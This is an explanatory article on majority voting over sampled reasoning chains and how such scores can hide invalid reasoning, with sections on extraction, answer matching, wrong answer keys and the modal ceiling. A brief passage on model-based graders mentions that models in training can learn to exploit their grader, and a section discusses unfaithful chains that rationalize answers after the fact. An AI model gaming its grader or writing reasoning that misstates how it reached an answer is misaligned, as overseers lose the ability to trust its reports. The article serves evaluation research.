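# Choosing one answer from many sampled reasoning chains, and the wrong reasoning this can hide

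## How a question with many sampled answers becomes one score

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Given a problem in arithmetic or physics, a current model usually writes some working before its answer. The working and the answer together make up a *reasoning chain*, or chain (also called a "trace" or "path"). If asked the same question again, the model will often produce a different chain, sometimes with a different answer. Developers make use of this variation by sampling many chains and applying a fixed rule to choose one final answer. The best-known rule is the majority vote, which *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed for this purpose. An evaluator then compares the chosen answer with an answer key and marks the question right or wrong.

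An evaluator who looks only at the chosen answer never sees the rejected answers or the reasoning behind the chosen one, and wrong reasoning sometimes leads to a right answer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) calls this the "right answer for the wrong reason" problem. It adds that most research still scores only final answers, because checking every step takes far more effort.

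### Why the chains differ

In one of Xiao and Zhu's example chains, a shopper buys three pairs of shoes at $40 each and two shirts at $20 each, with a 10% coupon. The response has six sentences: $120 for the shoes, $40 for the shirts, $160 together, $16 off, $144 to pay, and the answer again. They count each sentence as a step, though one could equally well split the text at each arithmetic operation.

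Differences between chains come from the way software picks each token. At every position the model computes a score, u, for each token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

Pr(token) = exp(u / T) ÷ (the sum of exp(u / T) over all tokens)

The software then draws a token at random with those probabilities. T is the *temperature*, a setting that the user or developer chooses. After "4 × 6 =", a model might put 90% on "24" and 10% on "22" at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2 the split becomes 75 to 25, and at 0.5 it becomes about 99 to 1. The software adds the drawn token to the input for the next one, so a chain that has drawn "22" will probably subtract from 22 in later steps. A high temperature gives more variety but, as Xiao and Zhu warn, worse individual chains.

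Even at a temperature of 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, repeated runs of the same prompt often give different texts. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the server's load varied. The server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), such early rounding differences can lead to quite different chains in reasoning models and change their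 measured accuracy. So even a single answer from a model is often one of several it could have given.

### Sample, extract, select, compare

Suppose an evaluator gives a model this question: "A box holds 4 rows of 6 eggs. A cook uses 2 for a cake and 4 for an omelette. How many are left?" The right answer is 18. The evaluator samples ten chains, which together form the *pool*. A chain's reasoning is valid if its steps follow from the question and from one another and support the answer.

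| Chains | Working | Final answer | Right answer? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 2 − 4 = 18 | 18 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 4 × 6 = 22; 22 − 4 = 18 | 18 | yes | no |
| 4 | 4 × 6 = 24; 2 × 4 = 8; 24 − 8 = 16; "18 are left" | 18 | yes | no |
| 5, 6, 7 | 24 − 4 = 20 (no cake) | 20 | no | no |
| 8, 9 | 24 − 2 = 22 (no omelette) | 22 | no | no |
| 10 | 2 × 4 = 8; 24 − 8 = 16 | 16 | no | no |

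Chain 3 contains two errors that cancel out. The product is 2 too low, and the working leaves out the 2 eggs for the cake. Chain 4 reaches 16 and then gives 18, with no step to explain the change. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) classifies this kind of step as incoherent. Its example is a step that adds 42 to 16 when nothing earlier explains the 42.

Once the chains exist, *answer extraction* takes the final answer from each and puts it in a standard form, so that "18" and "18 eggs" count as the same. This leaves ten numbers: four 18s, three 20s, two 22s and a 16. A *selection rule* reduces these to one answer. The majority vote returns the most common answer, 18, even though it has fewer than half the votes and so isn't strictly a majority. The evaluator compares 18 with the reference answer and, because they match, records a score of 1 out of 1.

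So the vote scores 100% on this question, although only 40% of the ten chains reach the right answer and 20% reach it with valid reasoning. All three figures are accurate, but they differ because the vote counts only the final answers, not the reasoning, and only the winning answer is compared with the correct one.

### Four ways of counting right answers

Researchers report results for sampled systems using several measures with confusingly similar names. The last column below gives the value of each measure for the egg question with five chains. These values hold if the model's true chance of giving each answer equals that answer's share of the pool (40% for 18, 30% for 20, 20% for 22 and 10% for 16), the chains are drawn independently, and ties are broken at random.

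| Measure | The chance that... | Egg question, five chains |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | a single sampled chain has the right final answer | 40% |
| pass@k, or coverage | at least one of k chains has the right final answer | 92.2% |
| maj@k | the majority vote over k chains is right | 49.0% |
| pass^k | all k chains have the right final answer | 1.0% |

The probability that all five chains miss is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 7.8%, so pass@5 is about 92.2%. The probability that all five are right is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1%. The figure for the vote takes more counting, but a fresh pool of five chains would return 18 only about half the time. The perfect score above therefore depended partly on chance, since the pool of ten got the answer right by one vote.

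Pass@k began in code generation. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces it to the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, where a sampled program passed or failed a set of tests, and criticises some later users for counting the test cases of one program as separate attempts. The k attempts have to be independent samples for the same prompt. Pass@k also needs a person or program that can recognise the right answer among the k. A vote does not, which is why Xiao and Zhu, who call maj@k "cons@k", consider it the more practical measure for a deployed system. Pass^k suits a user who needs the system to be right every time.

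*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested three models on the same 150 questions, with 16 responses to each. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the right answer appeared in at least one of the 16 responses in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the responses 43% of the time, so a better selection rule could in principle have chosen it. In the remaining cases, no rule that only picks from the sampled responses could have given the right answer.

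But a high pass@k is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rises with k for any model that has some chance of reaching the right answer, whether or not its reasoning is valid. The egg question reaches 99.4% with ten chains, even though half of the model's right answers to it rest on invalid working. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck, and limits k to 32 in its evaluation for that reason.

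### Three kinds of error behind a right answer

Six of the ten egg chains end in a wrong number, but the question gets the same score as if all ten were right. This may not matter much to a user who only ever receives the voted answer. It matters a good deal if the developer later switches to one sample per question to save money, because a single chain answers this question correctly only about 40% of the time. Anyone who looks at the extracted answers can see when chains disagree. Agreement is harder to interpret. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) points out that a model can give the same wrong answer on every sample, and that a check relying on consistency fails on those questions.

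Chains 3 and 4 are *false positives*, meaning they reach the right final answer through invalid reasoning. Without them, 18 would have two votes against three for 20, so the system would return 20 and score zero. Removing every invalid chain would leave 18 unopposed, but someone would have to read the working to identify those chains. Nobody can detect this kind of error from the extracted answers alone, because the four 18s are identical.

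In practice, models sometimes reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models each write one solution to each of 79 hard physics questions. One question asked which property of a violin changes under a mute, and in which direction. A model answered "down" because the amplitude falls, but the question was about the resonance frequency, which also falls, because the mute adds mass. Agreement between chains can also make a wrong step look reliable. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), which merges the steps of many chains into one graph, reports a medical question where six chains shared a step that called a birth defect an omphalocele, when the correct conclusion was gastroschisis.

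A chain can contain a wrong step that it later corrects. None of the egg chains does, but if chain 1 had opened with "4 × 6 = 20, no, 24" and gone on as before, it would contain a false statement and its final argument would still be sound. Some chains correct a mistake without acknowledging it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, give an example about two film stars driving to a premiere. One step has the actress leaving 9 minutes before her colleague arrives, and the next silently changes this to 21 minutes, which is correct. Across five models from 2024, an automated grader found such silent corrections in at most 0.12% of right-answer responses to grade-school problems, and in 0.44% to 2.07% of those on a harder mathematics benchmark. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models had seen many of these questions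 in training, in which case the corrections may come from remembered answers.

Corrected slips should be counted separately from false positives, because combining them can greatly change the reported failure rate. Of 237 physics solutions, 24 had a right answer but an error somewhere in the working. Yeadon and colleagues sorted these 24 by the role of the error. Eight errors were in an exploratory branch or were explicitly corrected, seven concerned side claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that did not affect the conclusion. Only two solutions lacked a sound argument for their answer. The failure rate is therefore about 10% or about 1%, depending on what counts as a failure. The sample is small, and there is some noise in the labels. The physicists and a separate panel of AI graders agreed on whether a solution contained any error in 79.3% of the cases that both had covered.

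Other researchers define flawed reasoning differently. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) prompts a model to mark a solution as flawed if any earlier step is invalid or unsupported, and lists skipped steps and random guessing among the flaws. Yeadon and colleagues do not count an omitted proof as an error unless it leads to something false. A terse but correct chain could therefore count as flawed under the first definition but not the second.

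### Valid is not the same as faithful

Written steps are usually called *faithful* if they reflect how the model reached its answer, which is a separate question from whether the written argument is valid. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) keep the two apart in *Measuring AI Reasoning* and propose a simple test of faithfulness, which involves changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes with it. In chain 1, an experimenter could replace 24 with 34 and let the model continue. If it now ends in 28, the written step probably affected the answer. If it still ends in 18, the answer came from something other than that step.

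In the egg example, chain 3 may be invalid but faithful, if the model computed 22, subtracted 4, and wrote down what it did, including its errors. Chain 1 may be valid but unfaithful, if the model had the answer from the start and wrote the working afterwards. The grading instructions in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) allow a chain to count as a rationalization after the fact even when every step is correct.

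Reading a single chain rarely reveals a model's leaning towards one answer. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and separately whether the salt flat lies south of the river. The model answered "no" 198 times out of 200 to the first question and 126 times out of 200 to the second. In the example they print, one chain's argument is based on hemispheres, and the other's is that the comparison is meaningless for places so far apart. Either argument might seem reasonable by itself, but together they suggest a leaning towards "no" that isn't stated in either chain.

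Papers define "unfaithful reasoning" differently, so the rates they report are hard to compare. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines a chain as unfaithful if a wrong step is followed by a right answer, so chain 3 would count as unfaithful whatever happened inside the model. The paper also acknowledges that a chain with every step correct may still be an after-the-fact explanation, and it adds a second definition based on intervening in the steps. Nwadike and colleagues would call chain 3 invalid and leave its faithfulness open. They give more weight to validity when judging whether a system can reason. Validity is also easier to check, because anyone can find the error in 4 × 6 = 22 by doing the arithmetic, while testing faithfulness requires the model and a way to rerun it.

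## Extracting and matching the final answer

The software that scores the egg question discards the working before comparing answers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes scoring as a pipeline from prompt to generated text, extractor, normalised answer and score, and argues that the extractor is part of the benchmark's definition. Two evaluators who use the same questions but different extractors are in effect giving different tests.

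### From a page of working to one number

The prompt usually includes an instruction to put the answer in a fixed place. A typical wording, from *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), is "Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within \boxed{}". In the typesetting language LaTeX, \boxed{} draws a frame around a formula.

Models don't always follow the requested answer format, so extraction programs try several patterns in turn. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) looks first for a number after the marker "####", then for a boxed number, then for the phrase "the answer is". If all of these fail, it takes the last number that stands alone in the text. Fewer than 0.1% of responses gave it nothing to extract, but this is weak evidence that extraction is accurate, because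 almost any response to an arithmetic question has a last number. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) instead uses a small language model to copy out the answer, on the grounds that reasoning models often depart from the requested format.

The program then normalises the extracted answer by stripping currency signs, thousands separators and units, and by reading "18.0" as "18". It compares the result with the reference answer character by character, as numbers within some tolerance, or with algebra software that tests whether two expressions are equal. A response with no extractable answer commonly counts as wrong. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) records "extraction failure" separately from "wrong answer", so readers can see how much of a low score comes from formatting, although both lower the accuracy figure.

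The extractor takes only the 18 from "18 are left" in chain 4. Any text ending in 18 would get the same mark, even if it had nothing to do with the problem.

A system that votes first uses the matcher to group the ten extracted answers so that equal answers pool their votes. The evaluator then uses it to compare the winner with the reference. A mistake in extraction or grouping can change which answer wins and so give users the wrong answer, whereas a mistake in the evaluator's comparison affects only one grade on one test.

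### Split votes, stray figures and unfinished chains

Suppose the egg question had asked what fraction of the eggs remains. Chains 1 and 2 answer 3/4, chains 3 and 4 answer 0.75, and chains 5, 6 and 7 answer 5/6. For MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses a rule that merges different LaTeX spellings of 1/2 but treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. Under that rule, the right answer's four votes are split evenly between 3/4 and 0.75, so 5/6 wins with three. This lowers the score, and a better matcher at the grading stage can't fix it, because the right answer has already lost the vote. Splitting can also raise a score if the wrong answer appears in two forms. *Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time* (2026) has a language model choose the most consistent answer, so that "2" and "two" count together. The result then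 depends on which answers that model judges to be the same.

A last-number rule can also extract the wrong number. If chain 1 of the original pool ended "18 eggs are left, enough for 4 more omelettes", the rule would return 4. That would leave 18 and 20 tied at three votes each, and if chain 2 ended the same way, 20 would win. When answers are open-ended numbers, such errors mostly lower measured accuracy, because a stray number seldom equals the reference answer. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a stray letter will match by luck about a quarter of the time.

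In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) show an example where a rule that extracts the last single capital letter mistook the "C" in a unit of measurement for option C. They applied five extraction rules to responses from five reasoning models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. A strict rule ranked the smallest of three Qwen3 models first, but a looser version of the same rule ranked the middle one first. They propose giving the model its own response followed by "Answer:" so that it states the answer again. This raised accuracy by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best hand-written rule for each model and moved the largest Qwen3 model to the top. Part of the gain may come from changed answers rather than more accurate extraction, since a regenerated answer can differ from the one in the response.

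Some responses name two answers. If chain 5 ended "20 are left, or 18 if the cake counts", a rule that keeps the last number would record 18, which would inflate the score and give the right answer a fifth vote. A rule that keeps the first number would record 20. Keeping the last is usually sensible because models correct themselves as they go. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) found both rules among the thirteen scoring scripts of MMAD, an industrial inspection benchmark. One reasoning model tended to restate the options before answering, and its accuracy on identical responses was 78.4% when the last match was kept and 68.9% when the first was kept.

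A response that reaches its length limit is cut off, sometimes before it gives a final answer. If Chain 1 stopped at "24 − 2 − 4 = 18. Check: 4 × 6", a rule that takes the last number would extract 6, and a rule that requires a boxed answer would find nothing. *Ask-E* (2026) marks a response wrong if it reaches 32,000 tokens without a boxed answer. This is defensible, but the score then partly measures the token limit. Extracting answers from unfinished responses, on the other hand, can give credit for luck. Between 2.8% and 6.8% of the responses that Jo and colleagues collected were unfinished at 4,096 tokens, and the best rule for each model still found the right letter in 25.5% to 42.1% of those. Blind guessing among four options would get 25%. In a vote, the developer also has to decide how to treat responses with no extracted answer. Dropping them favours whichever answer takes the least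 working to reach.

Some scoring programs assign an answer when they can't find one. On an MMAD question about whether a part was defective, a model replied "The object is a nail." The scoring code chose the option with the closest spelling, however distant, which was "Yes", and marked the response right. For two of the five small open models that Hasan and Lwowski tested, this rule gave accuracy 21 and 22 points higher than a rule that marks unreadable responses wrong. Human readers checked 110 of these responses. Only 23% of the responses committed to an option, yet the code had marked 72% right. The stricter rule also made errors, giving no credit to the 17% that gave the right answer in words, such as "No." The two rules gave identical scores for the three models that always wrote a clear option letter.

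The largest effect they measured was on ScienceQA, a school science benchmark whose code accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B)." Accepting both forms raised one model's score from 44.8% to 74.3%.

### Rule-based and model-based matchers

Once an answer has been extracted, hand-written rules or a language model can check whether it means the same as another answer. Rules rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used mathematical matchers on responses that GPT-4o had labelled, and checked a sample of the labels against human judgement. More than 99% of the answers that the matchers accepted were right, but they accepted only about 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on the hardest of four datasets. Such rules typically fail to match 3 hours with 180 minutes, or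 an angle of 0.5π with one of 90°. The matchers rejected more right answers from stronger models, so rule-based matching probably understates the best model's lead in a comparison.

According to *TinyV* (2025), the most common cause of such rejections is a difference in language, where one of the two answers contains ordinary words. Formatting and notation also matter. In February 2025, Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) announced that all 3,751 models ever submitted to the leaderboard had been rescored with a better matcher, Math-Verify. Xin's *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning and passed them to four matcher set-ups, two of which were settings of Math-Verify. The set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and the two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of them. With the default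 setting, 93% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation, often just a full stop or a line break at the end. Real responses don't contain such variants at these rates, so the percentages are not estimates of lost accuracy.

Xin also found a set-up that accepts wrong answers because it allows a relative error of 0.01%. It rejects 9,001 when the answer is 9,000 but accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. In a vote, such a tolerance can make the winner depend on the order in which the program groups the answers, because 10,000 matches 10,001 and 10,001 matches 10,002, but 10,000 doesn't match 10,002.

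Model-based matchers recognise more ways of writing an answer but tend to accept too many wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of matching errors and reports a 2025 comparison by Cai and colleagues. In that comparison, a rule-based matcher rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Measured accuracy is the true accuracy times the share of right answers accepted, plus the true error rate times the share of wrong answers accepted. If each matcher's rates held for every model tested, the measured accuracies would be as follows.

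| True accuracy | Score with the rule-based matcher | Score with the model-based matcher |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.8% | 53.7% |
| 80% | 71.7% | 73.8% |

The model-based matcher raises the weak model's score and lowers the strong one's, shrinking a 40-point gap to 20. It overstates accuracy when the true figure is below about 67% and understates it above that. More samples may not average these errors out, because the matcher's failures on the same question are correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 across eight responses to the same question, where 0 would mean no connection between failures and 1 would mean that they always occur together. Some of this correlation may reflect the difficulty of the question.

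More recent models do better, at least on other material. In *ENC-QA* (2026), a benchmark on nautical charts, GPT-5.6 Sol's grades differed from the human consensus on 6 of 93 answers. It rejected "Buckeye Reef 2" as a match for "Buckeye Reef", which both annotators had accepted, and accepted "Big Island Passage" for "Big Island", which both had rejected. The annotators themselves disagreed over whether "contour line" means the same as "depth contour", so part of the remaining error has no clear correct grade. Responses designed to fool the grader can cause much worse errors. Gupta and Joshi describe models that approved a response consisting of a single colon, though this is mainly a danger in training, where a model can learn to exploit its grader.

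Huang and colleagues combine the two kinds by applying rules first, then using a language model to check only the answers that the rules reject. This recovered about three percentage points of the right answers, while more than 98% of acceptances were still correct. The second stage can only add acceptances, so it would not catch an error like Xin's 10,001.

### Wrong answers in the key

Even a perfect matcher gives the wrong grade if the reference answer is wrong. If the key to the egg question said 20, the vote would still return 18 and score zero. A single chain would score 30% on average, because three chains in ten make the mistake that gives 20. A wrong key therefore lowers a voting system's score more than a single sample's when the model is usually right. Pass@k would give the system credit if at least one chain made the mistake that matches the key.

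Such keys are fairly common. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), whose expert review of the benchmark is known as MMLU-Redux, estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors of some kind. These include copying mistakes, where the source gives B and MMLU lists C.

Agreement among models can help find wrong answer keys. In a preprint of December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder compared 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that on 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. The researchers could resolve 63 of these cases. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts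 preferred a different option for the other. MMLU-Redux had already covered 34 of the 63.

How strongly this agreement counts against the key depends on how often the models would all choose the same wrong option when the key is right. If each of 12 models independently missed 10% of questions and chose at random among three wrong options, they would practically never all choose the same one. But models are trained on overlapping text and make related mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier models, used as judges, carried about as much information as two independent ones. If the 12 models were also equivalent to two independent ones, they would agree on a wrong option about once in 300 questions, or 18 times in 5,406. Yue and Vance found at most six such cases, the unresolved ones, so on MMLU, unanimous disagreement with a key seems to be strong evidence that the key is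 wrong.

Agreement among models against the answer key looks like weaker evidence of a wrong key in medicine. *From Small to Large* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 audit medical exam questions without seeing any model's answer. On 94 questions, at least eight of 12 models had agreed on an answer that the key did not list. The auditor's objection to the question or key held up in 59 of these, and its own answer matched the models' in 45. Eight of 12 is a looser test than unanimity, and the auditor is itself a language model that may share the others' mistakes. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) argues that even unanimous disagreement with the key warrants a review but is not evidence that the key is wrong. Its reason is sound, since models may share a gap in knowledge or misread a question in the same way, but the conclusion seems too strict given the MMLU result.

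*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models with 59 questions about published texts that had later been officially corrected. All five gave the corrected version on six questions and repeated the original error on three. For example, all five said that a test in an EU rule on plastics that touch food was optional, as the first printing did, although the corrected text makes it mandatory. Agreement from five more models trained on the same first printing would add almost no evidence that this answer is right.

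It helps most to have a way to settle the question without the models. One of the MMLU answer keys that Yue and Vance rejected was that importing a Chinese-made entertainment system lowers both US net exports and GDP. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. Anyone can confirm this from the definition of GDP, because the purchase adds to consumption exactly what it subtracts from net exports. The plastics rule can't be derived this way, so only the corrected regulation can settle that question.

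Unanimous disagreement also misses many bad keys, including 51 of the 85 in the comparison that MMLU-Redux had already corrected. A looser signal is that every model fails a question, whether or not their answers agree. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), human annotators disputed the official answer to 20% of the number questions in a set about images, but to 52% of those that all models failed. Correcting the keys may change scores more than rankings. When *From Small to Large* removed the 125 questions with upheld objections, every model gained two to three points, and the ranking of the 12 models did not change except that two tied models separated.

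## Majority voting

Once an extractor has turned the pool into a list of answers, a majority vote only has to count them. Wang and colleagues named the full procedure *self-consistency*. The developer puts a few worked examples in the prompt so that the model writes out its reasoning, samples m chains, extracts their answers a₁ to aₘ, and returns

the answer a with the largest value of Σ 1(aᵢ = a)

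where the sum runs over all m chains and 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if chain i ends in a and 0 if it doesn't. For the egg pool, the sum is largest for 18, at 4.

The method rests on the hypothesis that chains with correct reasoning, however varied, agree on their final answer more often than chains with mistakes do. In one of the paper's examples, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question asks how far apart the stops are. In its greedy response (temperature 0), the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached 25, one by computing 60 − 20 − 15 and the other by working out that the second stop was at mile 45 and subtracting 20.

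The hypothesis is plausible when there are many ways to be wrong and none is much more likely than the rest. It is less plausible when one mistake is easy to make, like forgetting the cake in the egg question. It can't hold in this form on a yes-or-no question, because all the wrong chains give the same answer.

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that voting over 40 sampled chains raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5%, with one greedy response, to 74.4%. Because the vote used 40 times as many responses, they also tested other ways of using 40 responses. With a smaller model, LaMDA-137B, shuffling the worked examples in the prompt 40 times and voting over the greedy responses raised accuracy from 17.1% to 19.2%, while voting over 40 sampled chains raised it to 27.7%. Most of the benefit usually came from the first five or ten chains. Weighting each chain's vote by the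 probability the model assigned it, normalised for length, gave PaLM 74.1%, no better than an unweighted vote, because the model assigned nearly all its chains similar probabilities.

### When more votes help and when they hurt

The usual argument for voting comes from a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each chain independently has a 60% chance of being right. Three chains are all right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so a majority vote of three is right 64.8% of the time. The first row of the table below shows the results of the same calculation for larger pools, and the second row shows the results when each chain has a 40% chance of being right.

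| One chain | 3 votes | 5 votes | 11 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% | about 98% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% | about 2% |

When a question has two possible answers, majority voting favours the one the model is more likely to give. If a benchmark mixes questions the model usually gets right with questions it usually gets wrong, its average score can therefore rise and then fall as votes are added. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on the easy half of the questions and a 45% chance on the hard half. A single chain scores 67.5% on average. Five votes score 69.9%, because accuracy on the easy questions rises faster than accuracy on the hard ones falls. The score then drops to 68.3% with 11 votes and about 58% with 101. It approaches 50% as more votes are added, with every easy question right and every hard one wrong.

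Most mathematical questions have many possible answers, and then a right answer can win with much less than half of the votes. Only its rank matters in the long run. In the egg question the model gives 18 with probability 40% and 20 with probability 30%, so 18 is the *modal answer*, the one the model gives most often. The table compares this with a model that has the two figures swapped. (The votes for 100 and 400 chains are approximate.)

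| Chains | Vote right, 18 at 40% and 20 at 30% | Vote right, 18 at 30% and 20 at 40% | Coverage, 18 at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 49% | 31% | 83% |
| 100 | 88% | 11% | over 99.9% |
| 400 | 99% | 1% | over 99.9% |

Majority voting can choose the right answer almost every time even if the model is right in only 40% of its samples, provided that its errors are spread over several answers. If the model is right in 30% of samples but gives one particular wrong answer more often, voting can fail almost every time, even though almost every pool of samples contains the right answer.

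### The modal ceiling

Bay and Yearick (2026) generalize this to a limit on vote accuracy in *When More Sampling Hurts*. As the number of chains grows, each answer's share of the pool approaches the model's probability of giving that answer, by the law of large numbers. If one answer is more probable than all others, vote accuracy on that question therefore tends to 1 if this modal answer is right and to 0 if it is wrong. Averaged over a benchmark, vote accuracy tends to the share of questions whose modal answer is right, which they call the *modal ceiling*. Coverage, by contrast, tends to 1 on every question where the model has any nonzero chance of giving the right answer, even when vote accuracy on that question tends to 0.

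They measured the difference on sampling logs released by other researchers. The logs come from 2024 Llama models, which are weak by current standards.

| Model and benchmark | Chains per question | One chain | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH-500 | 256 | about 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | up to 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | up to 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

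On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the small model produced the right answer at least once for nearly nine problems in ten, but majority voting selected it for fewer than half of the 500. Voting accuracy had nearly levelled off by about 64 chains. Since invalid reasoning can also produce a right answer, the 43-point gap probably overstates how many more problems the model could really solve.

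The same log shows how much voting depends on wrong answers being spread out. The model was right more than half of the time on only 20% of the problems, so the two-answer version of the theorem would limit vote accuracy to 20%. The other 25 points of vote accuracy came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but with such varied wrong answers that the right answer was still the most common.

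Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting reduced accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other, according to the summary in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Suppose a single chain has a 10% chance of being right on each of six questions and a 60% chance on each of four others, so it scores 30% on average. If the most common answer to each of the six is wrong, a vote over many chains scores 40%, because it loses 10 points on each of those six questions but gains 40 on each of the other four.

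The ceiling is fixed only for a given model, prompt, answer matcher and sampling method, including the temperature. In *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the temperature in steps of 0.1 on mathematical benchmarks. Single chains got worse, but the ceiling for voting rose, and was often highest near a temperature of 1. With few samples the best temperature was lower, because identifying the most common answer takes more samples when the answers are spread out. These results are consistent with Bay and Yearick's prediction, which they left for later work to test, that spreading the answers out should raise the ceiling.

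How many chains a vote needs depends mostly on the gap between the two leading answers. Li and colleagues derive a rule that the leader's margin over the runner-up, as a share of the pool, should exceed 1.16 divided by the square root of the number of chains. An answer that isn't modal would lead by that much only about 5% of the time. For ten chains the threshold is 37 points. In the egg pool, the answer 18 leads by only 10 points, so the pool is very weak evidence of which answer is modal. By this formula, a 10-point lead would need about 135 chains, which is somewhat too few because the derivation treats the two answers' counts as independent, even though a chain that ends in one can't end in the other. Allowing for this gives about 190 chains for the egg question. Bay and Yearick's advice that a few dozen draws are enough applies to the average question in their log, and close contests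 can need far more.

Some measurements on newer models are consistent with a ceiling on the vote's accuracy that is reached with few chains. In *ARBITER*, Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026) found that going from 24 to 56 chains changed accuracy on GSM8K by −0.15, 0 and −0.38 percentage points for three open models. They also compared the 24-chain vote with a single greedy response in nine combinations of model and benchmark. The vote was more accurate in seven, tied in one, and less accurate for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, where it scored 69.2% and the greedy response scored 71.4%. A greedy response can beat the vote even at the ceiling, because choosing the most probable token at every position doesn't always lead to the most probable final answer.

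*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) likewise found that gains level off early and that accuracy sometimes falls at high sample counts. It suggests that extra samples add noise to problems the model had already solved. That explanation is unlikely if "solved" means that the right answer is the most common one, because each added chain then makes the vote, on average, more likely to be correct. Questions whose most common answer is wrong would produce the same decline, as in the 90% and 45% example.

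The strongest models often give the same answer in every sample, so voting changes nothing. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) took five samples per question on the American law school admission test. On one official test, frontier models gave the same answer all five times on 92% to 97% of the questions, and their few wrong answers were also the same in every sample. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's wrong first answers and changed none of its right ones. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, voting corrected 98 answers and made 58 right answers wrong, a net gain of 3.9 percentage points.

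### Why chains share errors

The chains in a pool make the same mistakes even though they don't see one another. Bay and Yearick tested whether chains behave like independent draws by comparing five runs of 256 chains on the same problems. A problem's success rate varied from run to run by hardly more than chance would produce, and the estimated correlation between chains, once the problem is fixed, was 0.0007. So when many chains share an error, it is because each separately had a high chance of making it. Drawing more chains from the same model with the same prompt repeats that error in about the same proportion.

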